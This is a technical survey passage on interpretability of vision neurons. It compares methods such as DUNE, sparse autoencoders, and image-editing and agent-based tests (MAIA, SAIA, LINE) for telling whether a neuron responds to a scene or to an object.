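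Choosing the number of groups automatically removes one arbitrary decision, but it can't correct the error of comparing the wrong things. In the sink example, the whole-layer activations form two very clear groups, and any sensible rule would find both.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) both groups a neuron's activations by cause and sets the number of groups automatically. It takes the individual positions or patches that activate the neuron most strongly, and multiplies each input at that position by its weight to get the input's contribution. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then looks for dense clusters of similar contributions and leaves out ambiguous cases.

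DUNE turns each clump into a new unit. If an input clearly matters more to one clump, that clump's unit gets the input's whole weight. If no clump or set of clumps stands out, DUNE divides the weight equally. For example, a weight of 0.6 could go entirely to one of two units or be split into 0.3 for each. The parts always add up to the original weight, so the units' activations add up to the original activation and the network behaves exactly as before.

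| Method | What it compares | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors | average activations of the whole layer over the whole image | depends on a distance threshold |
| PURE | contributions from the layer below | chosen in advance |
| Comparison of classes | contributions from the layer below, averaged for each class | two classes at a time |
| Polysemanticity Index | CLIP's description of crops | two to five |
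| DUNE | contributions from the layer below at one position | found automatically |

Of these methods, concept vectors are the most likely to split a sink neuron by room. DUNE should be among the least likely, because it compares only the inputs at the sink's position, and a bathtub across the room matters only if it affects those inputs. In a transformer it may well affect them, because attention has already mixed information from the whole picture into every patch.

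### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't start from a particular neuron. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite all of a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. If *h* is the layer's list of activations, *z* the list of feature activations and *ĥ* the reconstruction of *h* from *z*, a basic version minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ|*zᵢ*|.

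The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will have one meaning, even where superposition has mixed several meanings in each neuron.

On average, the features seem closer to having a single meaning than neurons do, at least in some versions. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a score for how close a feature is to having one meaning and checked it against human judgements in a large study. Sparser and longer lists of features scored higher, and a type called the Matryoshka autoencoder gave the best results.

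Bağcı and colleagues compared several autoencoders with DUNE on a 768-neuron layer of DINOv2, allowing eight times as many features as neurons. Coherence in the table measures how similar a feature's top examples are. The prediction score measures how well a single description predicts the feature's activations over the whole test set. The last column gives the classification accuracy when the reconstructed activations replace the originals.

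| Features | Coherence | Prediction score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

In DUNE's comparison, the better autoencoders clearly improve on the neurons, but the basic one doesn't. All of them lose some accuracy because they reconstruct the activations imperfectly. Coherence also has a familiar problem with scenes. A feature that responds to sinks in very different rooms may score low if the measure picks up the differences between the rooms.

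Results for vision also lag behind those for language. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports single-meaning scores of 0.492 for vision and 0.869 for language in the same layer of a model that handles both. It raises the possibility that the activations for pictures mix object, background and texture.

### Whether autoencoder features separate scenes from objects

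These scores don't show whether a feature responds to a bathroom or to a sink, because a feature for either could have very coherent top images. The usual shortcut, checking where the feature is active, also works less well in transformers than in convolutional networks. In a transformer, a patch of plain floor may carry information about the whole room, so either feature could be active there.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found this kind of displacement in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. They trained Matryoshka autoencoders on layers of a CLIP model and traced each feature's activation back through the network to the parts of the picture that caused it. A feature they call "despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused the activation. The feature also required a frowning face. In layer 22, about 14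 of the first 100 features were active in places that didn't match their causes, while early layers had few such features. The researchers judged this by eye.

The researchers checked the tracing by starting with a blank image and adding patches of the original photograph. Adding the patches with the largest traced contributions first restored the features' activation faster than adding the most active patches first. The same procedure could help label scene features. If adding only the sink restored a supposed bathroom feature's activation, the feature would probably be a sink detector, whereas "bathroom" would be a better label if restoring it required the sink, the mirror and the tiles together.

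The "despair" feature suggests that some autoencoder features respond to combinations of things, as a scene feature might, but it doesn't show that scenes and objects have separate features. An autoencoder could learn one feature for bathrooms and another for sinks, or a single feature that responds more strongly to a sink in a bathroom. Training favors whichever gives the better reconstruction with few active features.

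Autoencoders can also split one meaning across several features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) shows features for grass, ceilings, staircases and paintings that leave holes in the areas they should cover, while other features activate on neighbouring patches instead. One reason is that the training objective scores each patch separately. Shuffling the patches would not change the total score, so training does not favour a feature that covers a ceiling over one that covers scattered pieces of it.

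Their alternative describes each patch with two sets of feature activations. It penalises the first set for differing between neighbouring patches and uses the second for edges and small objects. In artificial data with known concepts, it recovered the concepts better than standard autoencoders in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, its features also matched concepts and regions better.

A ceiling feature repaired in this way is still shared by bathrooms and bedrooms, since both have ceilings. Training that favors wide, smooth areas might also spread a feature from an object to its surroundings, so activity across a whole room would be weaker evidence that the feature responds to the room.

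*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats sparse autoencoder features as a source of hypotheses to test in controlled experiments. A supposed bathroom feature, like a bathroom neuron, needs to be tested by changing the sink and the room separately.

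## Testing scene against object with edited and generated images

Two ordinary photographs of bathrooms rarely differ only in whether there is a sink. In the invented set of 1,000 images, only 10 of the 100 bathrooms had no sink. Real photographs of bathrooms without a visible sink may be close-ups of a shower, which also leave out the mirror and most of the room, so a neuron might respond weakly to them for reasons other than the missing sink. Researchers can edit photographs or generate new images so that the sink and the room vary independently.

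### Four kinds of image

A simple test uses four kinds of image. The table gives idealised responses, where 1 means the neuron activates and 0 means it doesn't.

| The neuron responds to | Bathroom with sink | Bathroom without sink | Sink outside a bathroom | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sinks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bathrooms as a whole | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| sinks, but only in bathrooms | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
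| bathrooms or sinks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If researchers remove the sink from an image of a bathroom, a sink neuron stops responding but a bathroom neuron doesn't. A neuron that responds only to a sink in a bathroom also stops, so researchers have to show it a sink somewhere else to tell it from a sink neuron.

A toilet detector would produce the same pattern as a bathroom neuron if both bathroom pictures contained a toilet, so researchers would have to repeat the test with toilets, mirrors, bathtubs and other bathroom objects.

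The choice of the other place also matters. If it is a kitchen, a neuron that responds separately to bathrooms and stoves will activate and look like a neuron for bathrooms or sinks. Using the same kitchen without its sink as the fourth image reveals the mistake, because the stove still activates the neuron.

Covering small patches, as in the Places-CNN study, shows only whether a neuron's response depends on some part of the picture. Gupta and Kumar's patch swaps don't separate the object from the room either, because a patch can include the object's surroundings.

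### An agent that experiments on neurons

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, describe MAIA, a system that designs and runs such experiments itself. Its core is GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. To describe a neuron, MAIA typically goes through these steps:

1. It retrieves the 15 ImageNet images that activate the neuron most strongly, with the most active areas highlighted.
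2. It lists several hypotheses about what the neuron responds to.
3. It writes a short Python program that generates new images from text, or edits images, to test the hypotheses.
4. It reads the neuron's activations for these images, revises the list and runs more experiments.
5. It gives a description and one or more short labels.

In one experiment, MAIA compared a bow tie on a pet with a bow tie on a child. In another, it added antelope horns to a horse. The same tools could put a sink in a street or replace the sink in a bathroom with a cupboard.

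One of MAIA's instructions is poorly suited to the sink test. It tells the agent to update its hypotheses only if activations are higher than in earlier experiments. When the agent removes a sink, a fall in activation is the most informative result, and an agent that followed this instruction literally would ignore it. (Other instructions tell it to continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis.)

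The researchers tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three networks. They used each description to generate images that should activate the neuron and others that should not. The table gives the mean activations for ResNet-152, a large image classifier. MILAN is an earlier program that describes a neuron's top images without running experiments. The experts used MAIA's tools but labelled only a quarter of the neurons.

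| Source of the description | Images that should activate the neuron | Images that should not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 2.99 | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.37 | 1.14 | 2.23 |
| MAIA | 3.50 | 1.33 | 2.17 |
| human experts | 4.15 | 1.34 | 2.81 |

MAIA clearly beat MILAN but did no better than CLIP-Dissect, and neither of those methods runs experiments. The comparison is also too easy to show whether a neuron responds to a scene or to an object in it. The images that should not activate the neuron show unrelated things, such as a red bus or a field of flowers. The label "bathroom" would score well for a neuron that detects sinks, because generated bathrooms usually have sinks and the unrelated images don't.

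### Artificial neurons with known rules

Nobody knows the correct label for most real neurons, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial ones. Each uses a program that finds objects from a text description, and its activation is the program's confidence that the object is present. About half respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others follow an OR rule, such as "sink OR pool". The rest respond to one concept only when another is present. For example, one responds to a dog only if the picture also contains a leash.

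These last neurons follow the same rule as a neuron for sinks in bathrooms, but none has a type of room as its condition. The closest examples include a tent with a mountain and snow with a road. Not every OR neuron clearly combines unrelated meanings, since a sink and a pool are both basins of water.

Human judges saw a neuron's true rule and chose which of two descriptions matched it better. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to the experts' in 53%. They preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's in 83%.

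These results show that MAIA's descriptions can come about as close to a known rule as those of people using the same tools. However, the percentages combine all three kinds of neuron, so MAIA could have done well on neurons for single concepts and badly on neurons with conditions. The description that judges preferred also wasn't necessarily correct. If a neuron responded to sinks only in bathrooms, judges might prefer "sinks" to "shiny surfaces", even though "sinks" leaves out the condition.

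The artificial neurons are also simpler than some real ones. Rott Shaham and colleagues mention real neurons that respond to a pattern shared by different objects, such as bicycle spokes and flower petals. Their object finder can't imitate these neurons.

### When the agent's tools fail

MAIA's image editor sometimes failed to remove an object, removed the wrong one, or changed too much or too little of the picture. The image generator sometimes added or omitted things, and had trouble with requests such as "a flagpole without a flag", which is the same kind of request as "a bathroom without a sink".

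The researchers therefore instructed MAIA to replace objects instead of removing them. This makes the edits more reliable, but each edit now adds one object as well as removing another. If a cupboard replaces the sink and the activation stays high, the neuron may be responding to the room or to the cupboard. Trying several different replacements would help distinguish the two.

MAIA's descriptions also improved when DALL-E 3 replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5 as its image generator. The researchers conclude that the quality of the tools limits MAIA's performance.

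MAIA also tends to stop testing too early. After one generated underwater picture activated a neuron more strongly than any of the ImageNet images had, MAIA settled on a description specific to that picture. The researchers call this confirmation bias and recommend human supervision. The procedure in *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, may reduce the problem. It bases each description on the images that excite a neuron most and those that suppress it most, then tests the description on newly generated images in a computer model of the cortex.

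*Beyond Top Activations* ran MAIA with a newer language model, and on the first attempt the agent gave no description for about 10 neurons in a ResNet and about 20 in a vision transformer. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses a MAIA-style agent to label visual concepts and asks it for a conclusion after 25 rounds.

### Dogs and benches in different settings

Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA to separate objects from their surroundings. They trained a ResNet-18 on artificial pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against a particular background, such as a beach or snow. A neuron that responded to the beach would have helped the classifier on the training pictures but misled it on the test pictures, where the pairings changed.

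MAIA examined 50 of the network's last-layer neurons, often with a larger version of the two-by-two test that placed all four breeds in several environments. It kept only the neurons that responded to a single breed in every setting, which left 22. The original network, with all 512 neurons, classified 73.1% of the test pictures correctly. A simple classifier using only those 22 neurons reached 83.7%, compared with 75.7% for 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method and 70.5% for random sets of 22.

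This is good evidence that varying object and background separately can find neurons that depend less on the background. But some of the improvement may have come from MAIA also rejecting neurons that responded to more than one breed.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces a successor called SAIA, which studies a model's score for an object instead of a single neuron's activation. After reaching a conclusion, SAIA generates pictures of the object with and without the supposed cause. If the scores don't differ enough, it starts another round of experiments.

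The researchers tested it on 130 models with built-in dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives its full score only when the background is a beach. They then added ten models that each depended on two attributes. Five needed both attributes, such as a bench detector that required the bench to be wooden and on a beach. The other five needed either one.

SAIA found both attributes in 80% of the models that needed both, and in 20% of those that needed either one. A version of MAIA with the same tools never found both. These percentages are rough because there were only five models of each kind.

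SAIA's test pictures closely resemble the two-by-two design, since some contain both attributes and others contain one or neither. For the bench, a full set would show wooden and metal benches, each on a beach and elsewhere. Li and colleagues think SAIA did badly on the OR models because it stopped after finding one attribute. Suppose it concludes "wooden" and generates ten metal benches as a check, one of them on a beach. That bench will score high and the other nine low, so the conclusion will still look sound. Requiring equal numbers of all four kinds of bench would make the mistake much easier to see.

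SAIA also found that the CLIP image encoder relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. A model's response to an object can therefore depend partly on the scene, so a neuron's response could too.

### Removing objects from photographs of places

In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in a ResNet-50 trained to classify scenes. A language model proposed labels for each neuron, an image generator made five pictures for each label, and the researchers chose the label whose pictures produced the highest mean activation. They then took Places365 photographs that strongly activated the neurons and used an image-editing model to remove whatever the label named.

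Removing a volcano or a steam train from an image reduced the activation of the corresponding neuron almost to zero. Removing or altering a barometer reduced the activation of another neuron. These results support the labels, but they cover only the first two kinds of image in the two-by-two test. A neuron that responded to steam trains only at stations would also stop responding when the train was removed. The volcano result is even harder to interpret because "volcano" is also a scene category in Places365, so removing the volcano changes the scene as well as taking away the object.

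The researchers report that some edits failed to remove the object and others altered unrelated parts of the photograph. They also found that one neuron's activation rose after one of six edits. Some edited images differed in size from the original, which could lower the activation by itself. The researchers recommend checking the edits by eye. Removing an unrelated object of similar size would be another useful check. If this lowers the activation as much as removing the train does, the drop may not be due to the train's absence.

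Tests with generated pictures can also overrate a label. On average, a picture generated from LINE's label for a neuron in this ResNet-50 had a 94% chance of activating the neuron more strongly than a comparison image did, but the correlation between the neurons' activations and how well real photographs matched the labels was only about 0.04. A second model judged the match, and its errors may have lowered the correlation.

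One neuron scored 0.72 for "dumbbell", 0.62 for "barbell" and 1.46 for "weightlifting", which became its label. A generated picture of weightlifting probably contains a person, a barbell and a gym, so we can't tell from the score which of them are needed to activate the neuron. "Pool table" scored 0.88, higher than "dumbbell" or "barbell", which the label doesn't explain.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) argues that intervention tests show which inputs or neurons a model relies on, but not whether a verbal description fits a neuron. This criticism is fair for tests that measure only the classifier's answer, but it applies less to tests that edit the image and measure the neuron's own activation. If the label "steam train" is right, activation should fall when the train is removed. But it would also fall if the neuron responded to the train's smoke, so the label still needs to be tested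 against more specific ones.

### What else an edit changes

Removing a sink from an image may leave its pipes, taps and tiles behind. A neuron that responds to taps will then stay active, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it responds to the room. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) reduces this problem by slightly enlarging the outline of each object before a program fills the gap. Removing nearby objects significantly changed the predictions of classifiers and segmentation models, which shows that the surroundings matter to whole networks.

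Removing too much is just as misleading. In *Adversarial Scene Editing* (2018), an attempt to remove a horse also removed its riders. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a mask to restrict changes to the most relevant parts of the image. The method is meant to change a classifier's prediction, but a similar mask could keep an edit to the sink from altering the rest of the bathroom.

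*Visual Jenga* (Bhattad, Preechakul and Efros, 2025) removes the objects in a picture one at a time, in an order that keeps the scene plausible, until only the background is left. Doing this to a picture of a bathroom and recording a neuron's activation after each removal would show whether the activation drops when one particular object disappears or declines gradually as the room empties.

An image of a sink outside a bathroom is harder to produce. One approach is to keep the object and generate a new background, but *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) found that the image-filling program it tested did this badly, creating backgrounds with unnatural copies of the object's features. The program was better at filling the gap left by a removed object, which it had been trained to do.

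Inserting the sink into another photograph avoids generating a whole background. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) contains edited pictures of 25 kinds of scene, including bathrooms, kitchens and streets. One program removes an object, and another inserts a new one that is closely, moderately or hardly related to the scene. The dataset is meant for studying how models refer to objects, but the same method could produce most of the images for the two-by-two test.

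Even a perfect edit may be unlike any training image. If a sink in a street fails to activate a neuron, the neuron may need a bathroom scene, or earlier layers may not recognise the sink there. In the dog experiment, MAIA was instructed to avoid pictures very different from the training images, such as close-ups, which limited this problem. The breeds and backgrounds were familiar, and only their combinations were new. A laundry or a hairdresser's shop would therefore be a better place to test a sink than a street.

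### Graded responses

Real activations are rarely just 0 or 1, and the activation threshold can change which pattern a neuron seems to follow. Suppose a sink adds 4 to a neuron's weighted sum and the rest of a bathroom adds 2. The neuron subtracts a fixed amount and then applies ReLU.

| Amount subtracted | Bathroom with sink | Bathroom without sink | Sink outside a bathroom | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
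| 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sink contributes twice as much as the room in all three rows. But if any activation above zero counts as a response, the neuron seems to respond to bathrooms or sinks in the first row, to sinks in the second, and only to sinks in bathrooms in the third.

Reporting the activations themselves and how much the sink changes them in each place is therefore more informative. In the first row, adding a sink raises the activation by 4 in a bathroom and by 3 elsewhere, so the neuron responds mainly to sinks, and the room increases the response somewhat. Averaging over many pairs of images would also keep one bad edit from determining the result.

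Some neurons may follow none of the four patterns. *What is Missing?* (2026) deals with neurons that activate when a concept is absent. A neuron that responded only to bathrooms without a sink would have the pattern 0, 1, 0, 0. Its top images would all show bathrooms without a sink, so a researcher looking at them would see no reason to test the neuron with one.
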